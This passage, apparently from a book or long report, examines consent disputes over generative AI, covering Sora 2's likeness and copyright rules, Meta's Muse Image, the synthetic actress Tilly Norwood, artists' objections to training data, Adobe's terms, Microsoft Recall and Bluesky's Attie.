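OpenAI faced the question on a much larger scale with Sora 2, a model that generated realistic video with sound from a written description. It launched on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing ten-second clips. OpenAI had different rules for fictional characters, living people and dead people, and within three weeks it had faced objections over all three.

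Sora could use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about this only in the week or so before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Company officials told Reuters that the rule continued OpenAI's existing policy for generated images. Disney had already opted out.

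Users promptly made videos such as one of SpongeBob SquarePants giving a speech as a dictator (eWeek, *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*). Cartoon Brew reported that studios and agencies warned their clients to opt out and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. OpenAI changed course on 3 October (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app*, 2025). In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to block their use altogether. He also proposed sharing revenue with owners who agreed.

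OpenAI reversed the rule after three days. Asked why, Altman said that Sora "felt more different to images than people expected", as quoted in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. So OpenAI had carried over a rule from still pictures and learned only from the reaction that people saw video differently. The rule also left rights holders to police the use of their material, a practical defect that OpenAI could have foreseen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR (2025) that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use.

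For living people, Sora's launch rule was already opt-in. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, stated that Sora would block videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. Cameo let people add their own face and voice to the app and decide who could use them. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw permission at any time and see every video they appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts.

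Users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston even though he had given no such permission, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies published a joint statement, reproduced by SAG-AFTRA (2025), in which OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* attributed this to pressure from Cranston. OpenAI's policy on living people was already what Cranston wanted, but the company had failed to enforce it.

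The system card may help explain how OpenAI missed this. In tests with prompts designed to get round the rules, Sora's filters caught 98.4 per cent of sexual content that used somebody's likeness. OpenAI also published results for violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion. Its testers did examine the use of likenesses, but almost all the published scores concern what a video shows rather than whose likeness it uses. None measures how often the filters let through a recognisable person who had not consented, which is what happened to Cranston.

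The system card had no separate rule for the dead, and users found that Sora would depict them. Clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police spread across social media, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Others showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Users also made videos of Malcolm X, Elvis Presley and Amy Winehouse, according to Dawn's *OpenAI halts Sora 2 from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr*. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop generating videos of him while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Representatives of other dead people could now also ask OpenAI to exclude those people's likenesses.

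The table sets out the rules before and after these three weeks.

| | At launch | By 20 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Sora used them unless the owner opted out | Altman had promised owners control close to opt-in |
| Living people | Only people who had opted in through cameo | The same rule, with stronger filters |
| The dead | Sora depicted historical figures without asking anyone | Sora blocked King, and other estates could opt out |

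The dead therefore had the weakest protection. In a joint statement quoted in Graves (2025), *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, OpenAI and the estate agreed that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likenesses. But under the new arrangement, a family might gain control only after seeing the clips. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, also noted that OpenAI continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities.

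### The case against the new limits

Some users protested against the restrictions, which ruled out much of what they had enjoyed making. Altman wrote in his post that people were generating far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, and that many rights holders were excited about this "interactive fan fiction". A video made to amuse three friends does much less harm than one that spreads across social media, but a ban on a character or a face stops both.

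Free expression is also an argument for allowing imitation without consent, and OpenAI partly accepted it when it acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Novelists, cartoonists and impressionists have never needed their subjects' permission. If they did, the powerful could veto criticism, and families could block every unflattering portrayal of a famous ancestor. Sora's restriction on depicting King stops people from using it for racist jokes, but also stops a history teacher from using it to show a class what one of his speeches might have looked like from the crowd.

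People objected to the Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. partly because of their content. Deception is the usual reason given for treating such videos differently from cartoons, which nobody mistakes for recordings. OpenAI put a moving watermark on Sora's videos to reduce deception, and if that were the only problem, a good enough watermark might solve it. But the clip of King making monkey noises is degrading even to viewers who know AI made it, and it would be no less racist if King's estate had licensed it.

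### What became of Sora

OpenAI loosened its rules for living people again before it closed Sora. On 23 March 2026, it announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that the people in them had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made through cameo, which it now called "characters". But it no longer needed agreement from the person shown, as it did with cameo, and relied instead on the word of the user, who might be mistaken or lying.

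The next day the company announced that it was shutting Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September 2026 as the end date for the version that other software could use. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. Those reasons seem enough to explain the decision without counting it as a victory for Sora's critics, though AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recalled the alarm in Hollywood.

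Disney's role also makes it hard to attribute Sora's closure to the protest. Disney opted out at the launch but later agreed to license its characters to Sora and to show selected fan videos on its streaming service. The licence was due to take effect in early 2026, but VentureBeat, citing The Hollywood Reporter, wrote that the deal was off after OpenAI decided to close Sora. Disney evidently did not object in principle to people making AI videos of its characters, as long as it could set the terms.

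### Muse Image and the people in the background

For three days in July 2026, an Instagram feature of Meta's image generator, Muse Image, applied an opt-out rule to real people's faces. OpenAI had abandoned that kind of rule for cartoon characters nine months earlier. Mediaweek reported that Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations, collaborative ideas and personalised graphics. People mostly do these things with friends, whom they can ask for permission, but the feature worked just as well for strangers. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* pointed out that all anyone needed was a username. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen said that people should not wake up to find their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers, told Axios that no third party should use anyone's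 likeness without "clear, documented consent". The actor Hannah Einbinder complained on Instagram that Meta had turned the feature on automatically, according to Dawn.

One Instagram user quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* asked about children's faces, and about creators who film in public without the consent of the people around them. This is a harder problem than the default setting. Meta had limited the feature to adults' accounts, but adults post photos that include their children or strangers in the background. Those people have no setting to change, so an opt-in rule that would have protected Einbinder would not have protected a toddler whose aunt opted in.

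Meta said it had wanted "to give people control" over whether others could use their public content. It evidently accepted that people should have a say and thought an off switch was enough. Far more people will make a picture of a colleague when it takes one line of text, and when the feature is built into Instagram, they may also assume the colleague has no reason to mind. Removing the feature did not in itself stop anyone from downloading a stranger's public picture and editing it, and Muse Image still takes photographs as input, but the extra effort is a real obstacle.

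### Tilly Norwood, who is nobody in particular

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated young woman, presented to the film industry as an actress. Eline van der Velden, who created the character and runs the production company Particle6, said at an industry event in Zurich in September 2025 that several talent agencies were interested in representing it. Actors were furious, and some called for a boycott of any agency that signed it.

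SAG-AFTRA responded on 30 September, the day Sora 2 came out. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes the union's statement that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on the work of countless professionals. The union accused the makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". Van der Velden answered that the character was a creative work and did not replace a human being. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), she hoped people would welcome AI as "part of the wider artistic family". Her company has also claimed that using the character could cut production costs by 90 per cent, which is hard to imagine without hiring fewer people.

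In this case there was no clearly identifiable person to ask for consent, as there was with Johansson and Cranston. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, alleged that Particle6 had modelled the character on her, and Stella Hennen, a musician, posted a video comparing her own face with the character's. Both may have been sincere, but if two women recognise themselves in the same face, that face may resemble many people, and the resemblance alone is poor evidence that anyone copied either of them.

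If a studio made a character like Tilly Norwood using only the work of actors who had agreed and been well paid, the charge of stolen performances, which belongs to the wider dispute over training data, would no longer apply. But SAG-AFTRA also said that it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics" and that creativity should remain "human-centered". Those objections would apply just as much to this character, which could still put actors out of work.

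The contract that SAG-AFTRA negotiated with the Hollywood studios in 2026 strengthens the rules on consent and pay, and has separate rules for "synthetic performers". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines these as performers created entirely with generative AI who are not replicas of a specific person. There is no specific person to ask for consent, so the union bargained over when studios may use synthetic performers. The producers declared that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

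That wording is fairly weak. It states an intention where the union might have preferred a ban, and the two sides could argue for years about what counts as significant value, though "to the motion picture" suggests that a smaller wage bill alone should not count. Still, more than 91 per cent of those who voted approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Despite the protests, Particle6 announced in July 2026 that Tilly Norwood would play the lead in *Misaligned*, which Stein (2026) described in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’* as the character's first feature film.

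### How far the agreement on consent goes

OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the big talent agencies all say that nobody should make a realistic AI copy of a living person's face or voice without permission. In a joint statement, they endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would make this national law in the United States. Meta also said it wanted people to have control. Agreement is probably even wider about sexualised images of real people, such as those made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. But the organisations behind the joint statement mostly represent performers or had just been criticised by them, so their agreement is weak evidence of how strongly the public feels.

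The dispute over defaults is about how to treat people who never answer. Suppose that only 5 account holders in 100 find a setting like Meta's. An opt-out rule makes at least 95 of them available to strangers, and an opt-in rule makes at most 5 available, whatever the other 95 would have preferred. Opt-out therefore includes some people who would have refused, while opt-in leaves out some who would have agreed. For faces, wrongly including someone is much worse, because an embarrassing picture can circulate long after its subject finds the setting, while someone wrongly left out misses only a bit of fun and can still join. The argument is weaker for a fictional character like SpongeBob, who can't be embarrassed and whose owner has lawyers to protect its rights.

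Parody of living people is harder to fit into a consent rule, because people seldom agree to be ridiculed. Sora blocked depictions of public figures who had not signed up, and those who had could forbid videos that put them in embarrassing situations, as satire generally does. Private individuals deserve that protection. Politicians arguably don't, or not to the same degree, but making an exception for them would require someone to decide who counts as a politician and whether a given clip is satire or a smear.

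The dead can't consent or object to being imitated, so someone has to speak for them, and people disagree about who that should be and for how long. Relatives may know what the dead person would have wanted, but they may also want to protect a reputation or sell a licence. Relying on estates to object gives the most protection to famous people with organised heirs, and none to people whose families don't know that videos imitating them exist.

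The question of resemblance is the least settled of these. OpenAI's stated principle is that AI voices should not "deliberately mimic" a celebrity's distinctive voice. Sky met that standard if the casting records are complete and accurate. Johansson's complaint suggests a stricter standard, based on whom listeners believe they are hearing. That standard would protect her from an association she had refused, but it would also mean that the actress who recorded Sky needed Johansson's permission to sell her own natural voice.

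## Training data: consent, credit and payment

Unlike Scarlett Johansson, who could hear the voice she objected to, an illustrator whose drawings helped to train an image generator may never see a picture that resembles them, and often can't find out whether the developer used them. Many illustrators, writers and programmers still object to the use of their work as training data, and their demands usually come down to consent, credit and compensation. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces that phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 in connection with Indigenous peoples' cultural property.

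### How a model learns from existing work

A generative model starts as a large set of numbers that produce nonsense. To train it, developers take existing works, hide or distort part of each one, have the model predict what is missing, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. A text model predicts the next word. Many image generators learn to remove visual noise added to captioned pictures. The one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025 instead makes a picture piece by piece, much as a text model writes a sentence.

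For models that predict one piece at a time, the usual penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. If p was 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61, and an adjustment that raises p to 0.25 cuts it to about 1.39. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model has learned patterns, such as which colours and faces tend to go with a painter's name. It does not store the pictures as files, although models can sometimes reproduce a work almost exactly.

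A complaint about one copied output is fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare the two pictures, and the company can block the copy. The objection to training applies even if every output is new, because the company has used someone's work to build a product that may compete with them. Looking at the product's pictures won't settle whether that was fair, and blocking a picture doesn't undo the training.

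### Adobe's terms of use

In early June 2024 a pop-up told users of Photoshop and other Adobe software that the company had "clarified that we may access your content through both automated and manual methods". Users had to click "Accept and Continue" to keep using the programs. *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024) explains that Adobe had changed the terms on 17 February, but that most users noticed only when the pop-up appeared. Some had signed confidentiality agreements with clients and feared that Adobe's access would break them. A concept artist quoted by AppleInsider complained that even uninstalling Photoshop required agreeing to the terms.

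The change was small. According to TechRadar, Adobe changed "we will only access" to "we may access" and added the words about automated and manual methods. The new text still limited access to certain purposes. Users were more alarmed by a sentence, reproduced by VentureBeat, that let automated systems analyse their files "using techniques such as machine learning" to improve Adobe's services. That sentence probably wasn't new, because a version of the terms that still said "will only" had a very similar one.

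People also found a licence that Adobe had not changed, which allowed the company to copy, modify and "create derivative works based on" their content. AppleInsider and Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change, says it doesn’t train AI on* (2024) quoted the licence without its opening words. Consumer Reports' *Photoshop of Horrors* includes them: "Solely for the purposes of operating or improving the Services and Software". Those words narrow the licence, but perhaps not enough to exclude AI training, since training Photoshop's AI tools on customers' files would arguably improve Photoshop. AppleInsider pointed out that nothing in the terms ruled out such training.

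Adobe explained on 6 June that the policy was years old and that it needed access to customers' files to run features such as background removal and to act against prohibited content. It also said that it did not train Firefly, its family of generative AI models, on those files. Four days later it promised to put this commitment into the contract. The revised terms, published on 18 June, bar Adobe from training generative AI on users' content, except for content they submit to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for images. Adobe kept that clause in its October 2025 terms (Adobe, 2025).

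The fear seems to have been mistaken about what Adobe was doing, though customers had only Adobe's word for that. It was much more reasonable as a reading of the contract. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, said that "people were justifiably concerned", according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024). He also acknowledged, according to Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024), that the confusion had extended to Adobe's own employees, which makes it hard to blame customers for misunderstanding the terms.

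The mistake showed that customers wanted a promise about the future as well as an account of current practice. In a thread on Adobe's forum, *Adobe now requires the Right to Acces your work* (2024), one user feared that Adobe's AI might "generate in the same style of your work". Another wrote that what Adobe would not use their art for "also needs to be explicitly stated". The revised terms have a passage headed "What Adobe Does Not Do". Others in the thread called the affair misinformation, and one pointed out that people who used Microsoft's or Google's cloud services had already agreed to similar terms.

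The contract that contains Adobe's promise also allows the company to change its terms, and customers who reject the new ones must stop using the software. That choice angered people in June. Switching to a competitor wouldn't necessarily help. Consumer Reports found that Skylum, which makes photo-editing software, claimed the right to "monetize and otherwise fully exploit" material that users submitted, although a rival program, Photopea, processed files entirely on the user's device. Some customers canceled their Adobe subscriptions. Thacker counted more than 500 replies to Adobe's post about the revised terms, most negative and some from people who didn't believe the company.

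Adobe gave customers who feared it would train AI on their work a written promise that it would not. Contributors to Adobe Stock had a stronger grievance than most of the people who protested, because Adobe had trained Firefly on their pictures. It paid them a bonus, but they could not opt out, and Thacker cites a report that Adobe had not sought their explicit consent first.

### Pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli

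OpenAI released its new image generator on 25 March 2025, and within days social media was full of selfies, family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli. Hayao Miyazaki co-founded the Japanese animation studio, which made *Spirited Away*. Demand for the feature crashed the system, according to the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025). AP's *ChatGPT’s Viral Studio Ghibli-Style Images Highlight AI Copyright Concerns* described fans of the studio as delighted.

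In a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the artist Karla Ortiz said OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote its products. Ortiz, who grew up with Miyazaki's films and was suing other makers of image generators, called this "an insult" and "exploitation." GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* reported that the White House then posted a picture of a weeping Dominican woman in the Ghibli style.

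The fans' enjoyment and Ortiz's anger are compatible. Millions of people may have wanted these pictures because they loved the films. Their use of the tool is good evidence that they valued it, but very poor evidence that they thought the training was fair, since nobody had to consider that question before uploading a photograph. Most users also had little to lose, because any harm to livelihoods would fall on illustrators and animators, who are a tiny share of the people enjoying the tool.

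OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document dated the day of the launch, said that the company had taken a "conservative approach" and made the system refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, presented this rule as a response to the backlash, but the date makes that unlikely. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* also found the same rule in the 2023 document for DALL·E 3, an earlier image generator.

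The rule did not stop the Ghibli pictures because it covered individual living artists, while OpenAI allowed "broader studio styles". In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, ChatGPT applied this distinction inconsistently, refusing some requests for Ghibli-style images and fulfilling others.

The distinction has some merit, because a studio's style is the work of many people and a ban on imitating any studio would rule out a lot of harmless homage. But many people think of Ghibli's style as Miyazaki's, so refusing requests that named him, a living artist, while accepting those that named his studio gave him little protection. OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. A single deepfake can do obvious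 harm, but the harm Ortiz had in mind comes from millions of cheap pictures together and would not be visible in any one family portrait.

Even if OpenAI enforced its refusal rule perfectly, the objection to training would remain. It needed the rule because its model could, as the company acknowledged, imitate some artists when a user named them. There may also be a complaint about copying. Copyright doesn't protect style as such, but a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) said one could freeze a frame of *Spirited Away* and find "identical elements or substantially similar elements" in the AI pictures.

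Critics of the images often quoted Miyazaki calling AI animation "an insult to life itself". He said this in a documentary shown in 2016, after researchers from the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory showed him a demonstration. According to Anime News Network (2016), their program had learned to move a human figure forward while ignoring concepts such as pain, and the result looked like a zombie. The Decoder adds that the figure used its head to move and that the researchers had horror in mind. Miyazaki thought of a disabled friend who struggled even to shake hands, and couldn't find the figure entertaining.

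So he was not judging images in his own style or talking about consent or training data. But he was objecting to more than the zombie. He said he would never want to use the technology in his work, and one of the researchers said their goal was to "build a machine that can draw pictures like humans do", as New Atlas reported. People can fairly quote him as refusing AI for his own films, but they are guessing if they quote him on what ChatGPT's users did nine years later.

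### Interviews with creative workers

Kyi and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 20 of the people affected: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers, recruited through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. The participants were 28.6 years old on average, and 12 were company employees. With a group like this, the interviews can show what people mean when they ask for consent, credit and compensation, but not how common their views are.

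Nearly all the participants in Kyi and colleagues' study wanted companies to ask before training on their work. They also wanted to know how the company would use it and for how long, and to have enough time to decide. Those who thought consent unnecessary were employees who regarded their work as the company's property. Others doubted that an employee could refuse. One software engineer said the company could do whatever it wanted with the staff's code, and Kyi and colleagues warn that people who are short of work may not really be free to refuse.

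People's views on consent can also change. Another engineer was fairly comfortable with training because the tools weren't very powerful yet, but would be much more reluctant if the tools could threaten future jobs. Almost all participants thought generative AI was not yet good enough to replace them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so some of them might answer differently now, and a company that asked only once would miss the change.

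All 20 wanted compensation. Many employees thought their salary was enough while they worked at the company, but expected more if it kept using their work after they left. Payment was not always enough, though. A product designer didn't much care about training on designs made for an employer, but "would be mad" about training on personal projects.

They disagreed most about credit. Some wanted recognition, while others thought they weren't famous enough for credit to matter or that it should go to their employer. Some wanted to stay anonymous because they couldn't control what a model's users would make. The product designer dreaded a far-right group generating images from a model trained on their work. That doesn't seem far-fetched after the White House's Ghibli-style post, which a credit line would have made worse.

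These are conditions for using AI, and few amount to rejecting it. Some designers and artists in the study preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain images, and gave Adobe Firefly as an example. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly conditional judgements from interviews with 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, social networks that news coverage often describes as anti-AI.

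### Does knowing about training change people's minds?

Most people who look at AI pictures are not illustrators and may never have thought about training data. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, and her colleagues tested whether learning about it changes how people judge the pictures. Bara describes the three experiments, each with 100 participants, in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

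In the first experiment, the researchers used DALL·E 3 to generate 20 landscapes and 20 portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants saw the pictures without explanation. The other half read a short text explaining that the model learns from a large collection of art images with descriptions, such as the artist's name, and generates new images from prompts. Participants rated how much they liked the pictures and how acceptable it was to make them with AI, to earn money or prestige from them, and to call them art. Those who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially as a source of money or prestige, but liked them just as much.

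The text didn't mention permission, payment or lost work, so readers must have supplied the moral objection themselves. They objected even though Sorolla died in 1923 and could neither consent nor lose commissions. They may have been thinking of other artists in the collection, or may have felt that imitating a painter by name was wrong in itself.

The comparison group read nothing, so the experiment can't show whether the fall came from learning about training or from being prompted to think about how the pictures were made. Bara's article also doesn't give the size of the fall, so it is unclear how much it would matter to a company.

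In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised. This did not make the works more acceptable to people who knew how AI had made them. In the third, people who had received no explanation quickly matched AI and human paintings with words such as "good" and "bad". They showed no strong automatic preference for AI or human paintings. Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. That fits the results, but the experiments recorded reactions to one short text, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether their new opinion lasted.

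People can like a picture without approving of it, which helps explain the Ghibli episode. The same difference appeared in the art market in early 2025, when Christie's sold a collection of AI art for more than $700,000, above its estimates, while over 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the models on copyrighted work without consent.

### The case for training without permission

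Defenders of training can point out that every illustrator learned partly by looking at other people's pictures, usually without asking. If a student may watch every Ghibli film and then draw in that style for a living, they can argue, a company may do something similar with software. Critics usually point to scale, since the student spends years learning and becomes one more competitor, while a model can serve millions of customers at once. This answer makes the objection depend on the model's effect on the market. The engineer who would have allowed training only while the tools were weak reasoned in much the same way. Anyone who thinks that using a person's work without asking is wrong in itself needs a different argument, one that explains why the student may do it.

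People also benefit from access to these tools. A parent who can't draw can have a portrait of their child in a style the family loves, and most such parents would never have hired an animator, so their portraits didn't take a sale from one. Letting creators withhold their work might also make the models worse for everyone. Jackson reports that policy experts warn it could make models biased, presumably because the creators who agreed would not be representative of all creators.

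Another objection to licensing is that it favours large owners. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a billion pictures, or ten cents each. An agency with 50 million pictures receives $5 million, while an illustrator with 200 receives $20, which might not cover the time needed to read the contract. Small developers couldn't afford the bill. Adobe could train Firefly on licensed pictures partly because it already ran a large image marketplace. These are good reasons to doubt that individual deals would help most artists, but they don't justify paying nothing. Musicians have long used collecting societies to gather small payments that no songwriter could collect alone.

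### Rulings, settlements and licences

In the United States, developers rely mainly on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying damages the market for the original. An expert told GZERO Media in spring 2025 that the question was "very much open" and that a model marketed for imitating a particular author might be harder to defend in court. Within months, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta accepted that training on copyrighted books could be fair use.

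The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated books, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims. This met a demand for payment, but Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. The judge had allowed training on books that the company had bought and scanned, so the settlement did not give authors a right to refuse such use of their work.

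Licences can provide both consent and payment, but it is usually the rights holder who consents and gets paid. OpenAI has signed deals with publishers, and it also had one with Disney over Sora, since abandoned. A journalist or animator whose employer owns the work may have no say in such a deal and no share of the money. Licences had also not replaced unlicensed material by September 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) still listed information "publicly available on the internet" in the training data, alongside material from partners, users and the company's own trainers. An illustrator who puts a portfolio online makes it publicly available for people to look at, without agreeing to its use in training.

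Credit is harder to provide than payment. Kyi and colleagues note that American law gives creators no general right to attribution, although most other countries protect it strongly. Even a willing developer would struggle to name the artists whose work contributed to a particular generated picture, because each training image may have changed the model only slightly. Publishing a list of the works used would be more practical. Illustrators could then check whether a company had trained on their drawings, though the list would bring them much less recognition than a signature does.

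An agreement about training data doesn't protect anyone from being replaced, as the dispute over Tilly Norwood showed. Even if Adobe trains Firefly only on content it has the right to use, as it says, an illustrator can still lose a commission to Firefly.

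## AI features added to or removed from existing products

Adobe's pop-up alarmed people partly because it appeared in software they already depended on for work. Companies add many AI features this way, to products that people chose for other reasons. Users judge how a feature is introduced as well as what it does, so they may tolerate a capability in one product and reject it in another. Removing AI can also anger people, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o.

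### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI on the computer itself. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and reads the text in it, so that the owner can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compared it to a "photographic memory". Early testers at the company had used it to find old presentations and review online courses. Microsoft promised the screenshots would stay on the computer and that it would not use them to train the AI on these PCs.

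Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, got Recall running before its release. He reported in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall saved the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database file. Encryption protected the file if somebody stole the laptop, but not from malicious software running while the owner was logged in, which is how criminals usually steal data. Several days of activity took up only about 90 kilobytes. When Beaumont tried a common data-stealing program on his own machine, Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the program had taken his Recall data.

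Better engineering could fix these faults, but Beaumont also questioned whether people wanted such a record at all. He wrote that Windows users make mistakes they don't always want to remember, and that the privacy specialists he had talked to were extremely worried about victims of domestic abuse. He also accused Microsoft of "wordsmithing" for calling Recall optional when it was on by default.

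On 7 June, Microsoft said it had heard "a clear signal" and changed Recall before any customer had it. Recall would be off by default, and users would have to confirm they were present through Windows Hello, a face, fingerprint or PIN check, before searching their history. Microsoft also encrypted the search database and made Recall decrypt pictures only after that check. Six days later, it postponed the general release planned for 18 June and decided to offer Recall to volunteer testers first.

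Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) described a more thorough redesign. Recall now processed its data in a protected area of memory, isolated even from administrators. A filter, on by default, was meant to leave out passwords and credit card numbers, and users could remove Recall from Windows entirely. According to Voss, the redesigned version reached general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

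The new default addressed the complaint about wordsmithing, and the encryption addressed much of the complaint about theft. Neither does much to protect someone whose partner controls the computer. Once Recall is set up, it accepts a PIN as a fallback, and an abusive partner may know the PIN or demand it. The partner could also turn Recall on.

The owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone whose words appear on the screen. Beaumont found that Recall kept messages even after the messaging app had automatically deleted them, so a disappearing message could be stored permanently on somebody else's computer. People in the background of photographs used by Meta's Muse Image face a similar problem. *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) highlighted one response. The messaging app Signal blocked Recall by marking its window as copyright-protected material, which Recall does not save.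 Signal warned that this could interfere with screen readers, so protecting senders could make the app harder for blind users to use.

People still disagree about whether the redesign is secure. In March 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah reported that software running under the owner's account could extract Recall's content after decryption. He compared Recall to a vault with a titanium door set in a drywall wall. Microsoft closed the case a month later, saying that the access he described was within Recall's documented design, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

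Microsoft has since tested an app that lets users choose what to record. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes how people save web pages, files or screenshots to it and then search them with AI. Microsoft has not confirmed that it will release the app or that the app is related to Recall. The first reactions were "rather negative", according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. This suggests that some people objected to more than Recall's automatic screenshots. Others may have stopped trusting Microsoft with this kind of product.

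Pantheon has drawbacks too. People have to remember to save things, and they often don't know in advance what they will want to find. Recall was meant to solve that problem. The tested version of Pantheon could also use AI models in the cloud, while Recall does its processing on the computer. People might prefer Pantheon if they want to choose what the software saves, or Recall if they mainly want their data to stay on their computer.

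### Bluesky's Attie

On 28 March 2026, Bluesky, a social network similar to X, announced Attie, an app in which people describe the posts they want to see and an AI model builds a feed to match. Attie was separate from the Bluesky app, so nobody had to switch it off. Toni Schneider, the interim chief executive, said it was "not part of the Bluesky app", according to *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026). Jay Graber, who ran the project, said that AI "should serve people, not platforms".

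Within days, 125,000 users had blocked the account for Attie, Bluesky's new AI, while 1,500 followed it, according to a Mashable story quoted in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. The number of blocks soon passed 140,000. Only US Vice President JD Vance's account had more blocks, with over 180,000, according to ForkLog's *Bluesky’s AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks*.

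Almost none of the people who blocked Attie could have tried it, because it was open only to conference attendees and people invited from a waiting list. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) makes this point and also argues that the comparison with Vance is misleading, because Bluesky users can subscribe to block lists that other people maintain, and one person's decision to add an account may produce thousands of blocks. The total is therefore poor evidence of how many people considered Attie and rejected it, and no evidence of how well it works.

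The blocks show that making an AI product optional doesn't always prevent a backlash. In November 2024, just after X changed its terms to allow training generative AI on users' posts, Bluesky said it had "no intention" of doing so. Attie uses a model to build feeds, which is different from training one on posts, so it didn't obviously break that promise. But people who had joined Bluesky to get away from AI may have understood the promise as a description of the kind of place it would be. They can keep Attie out of their own feeds, but they can't stop the company from putting its effort into AI or other users from using it.

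### Google Earth's invented satellite pictures

Google Earth shows satellite and aerial pictures of the planet. On 30 July 2026 Google added a button that let users zoom in on a place and generate an AI picture of what they typed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) lists uses Google suggested, including drawing up property plans and showing Pompeii before the eruption.

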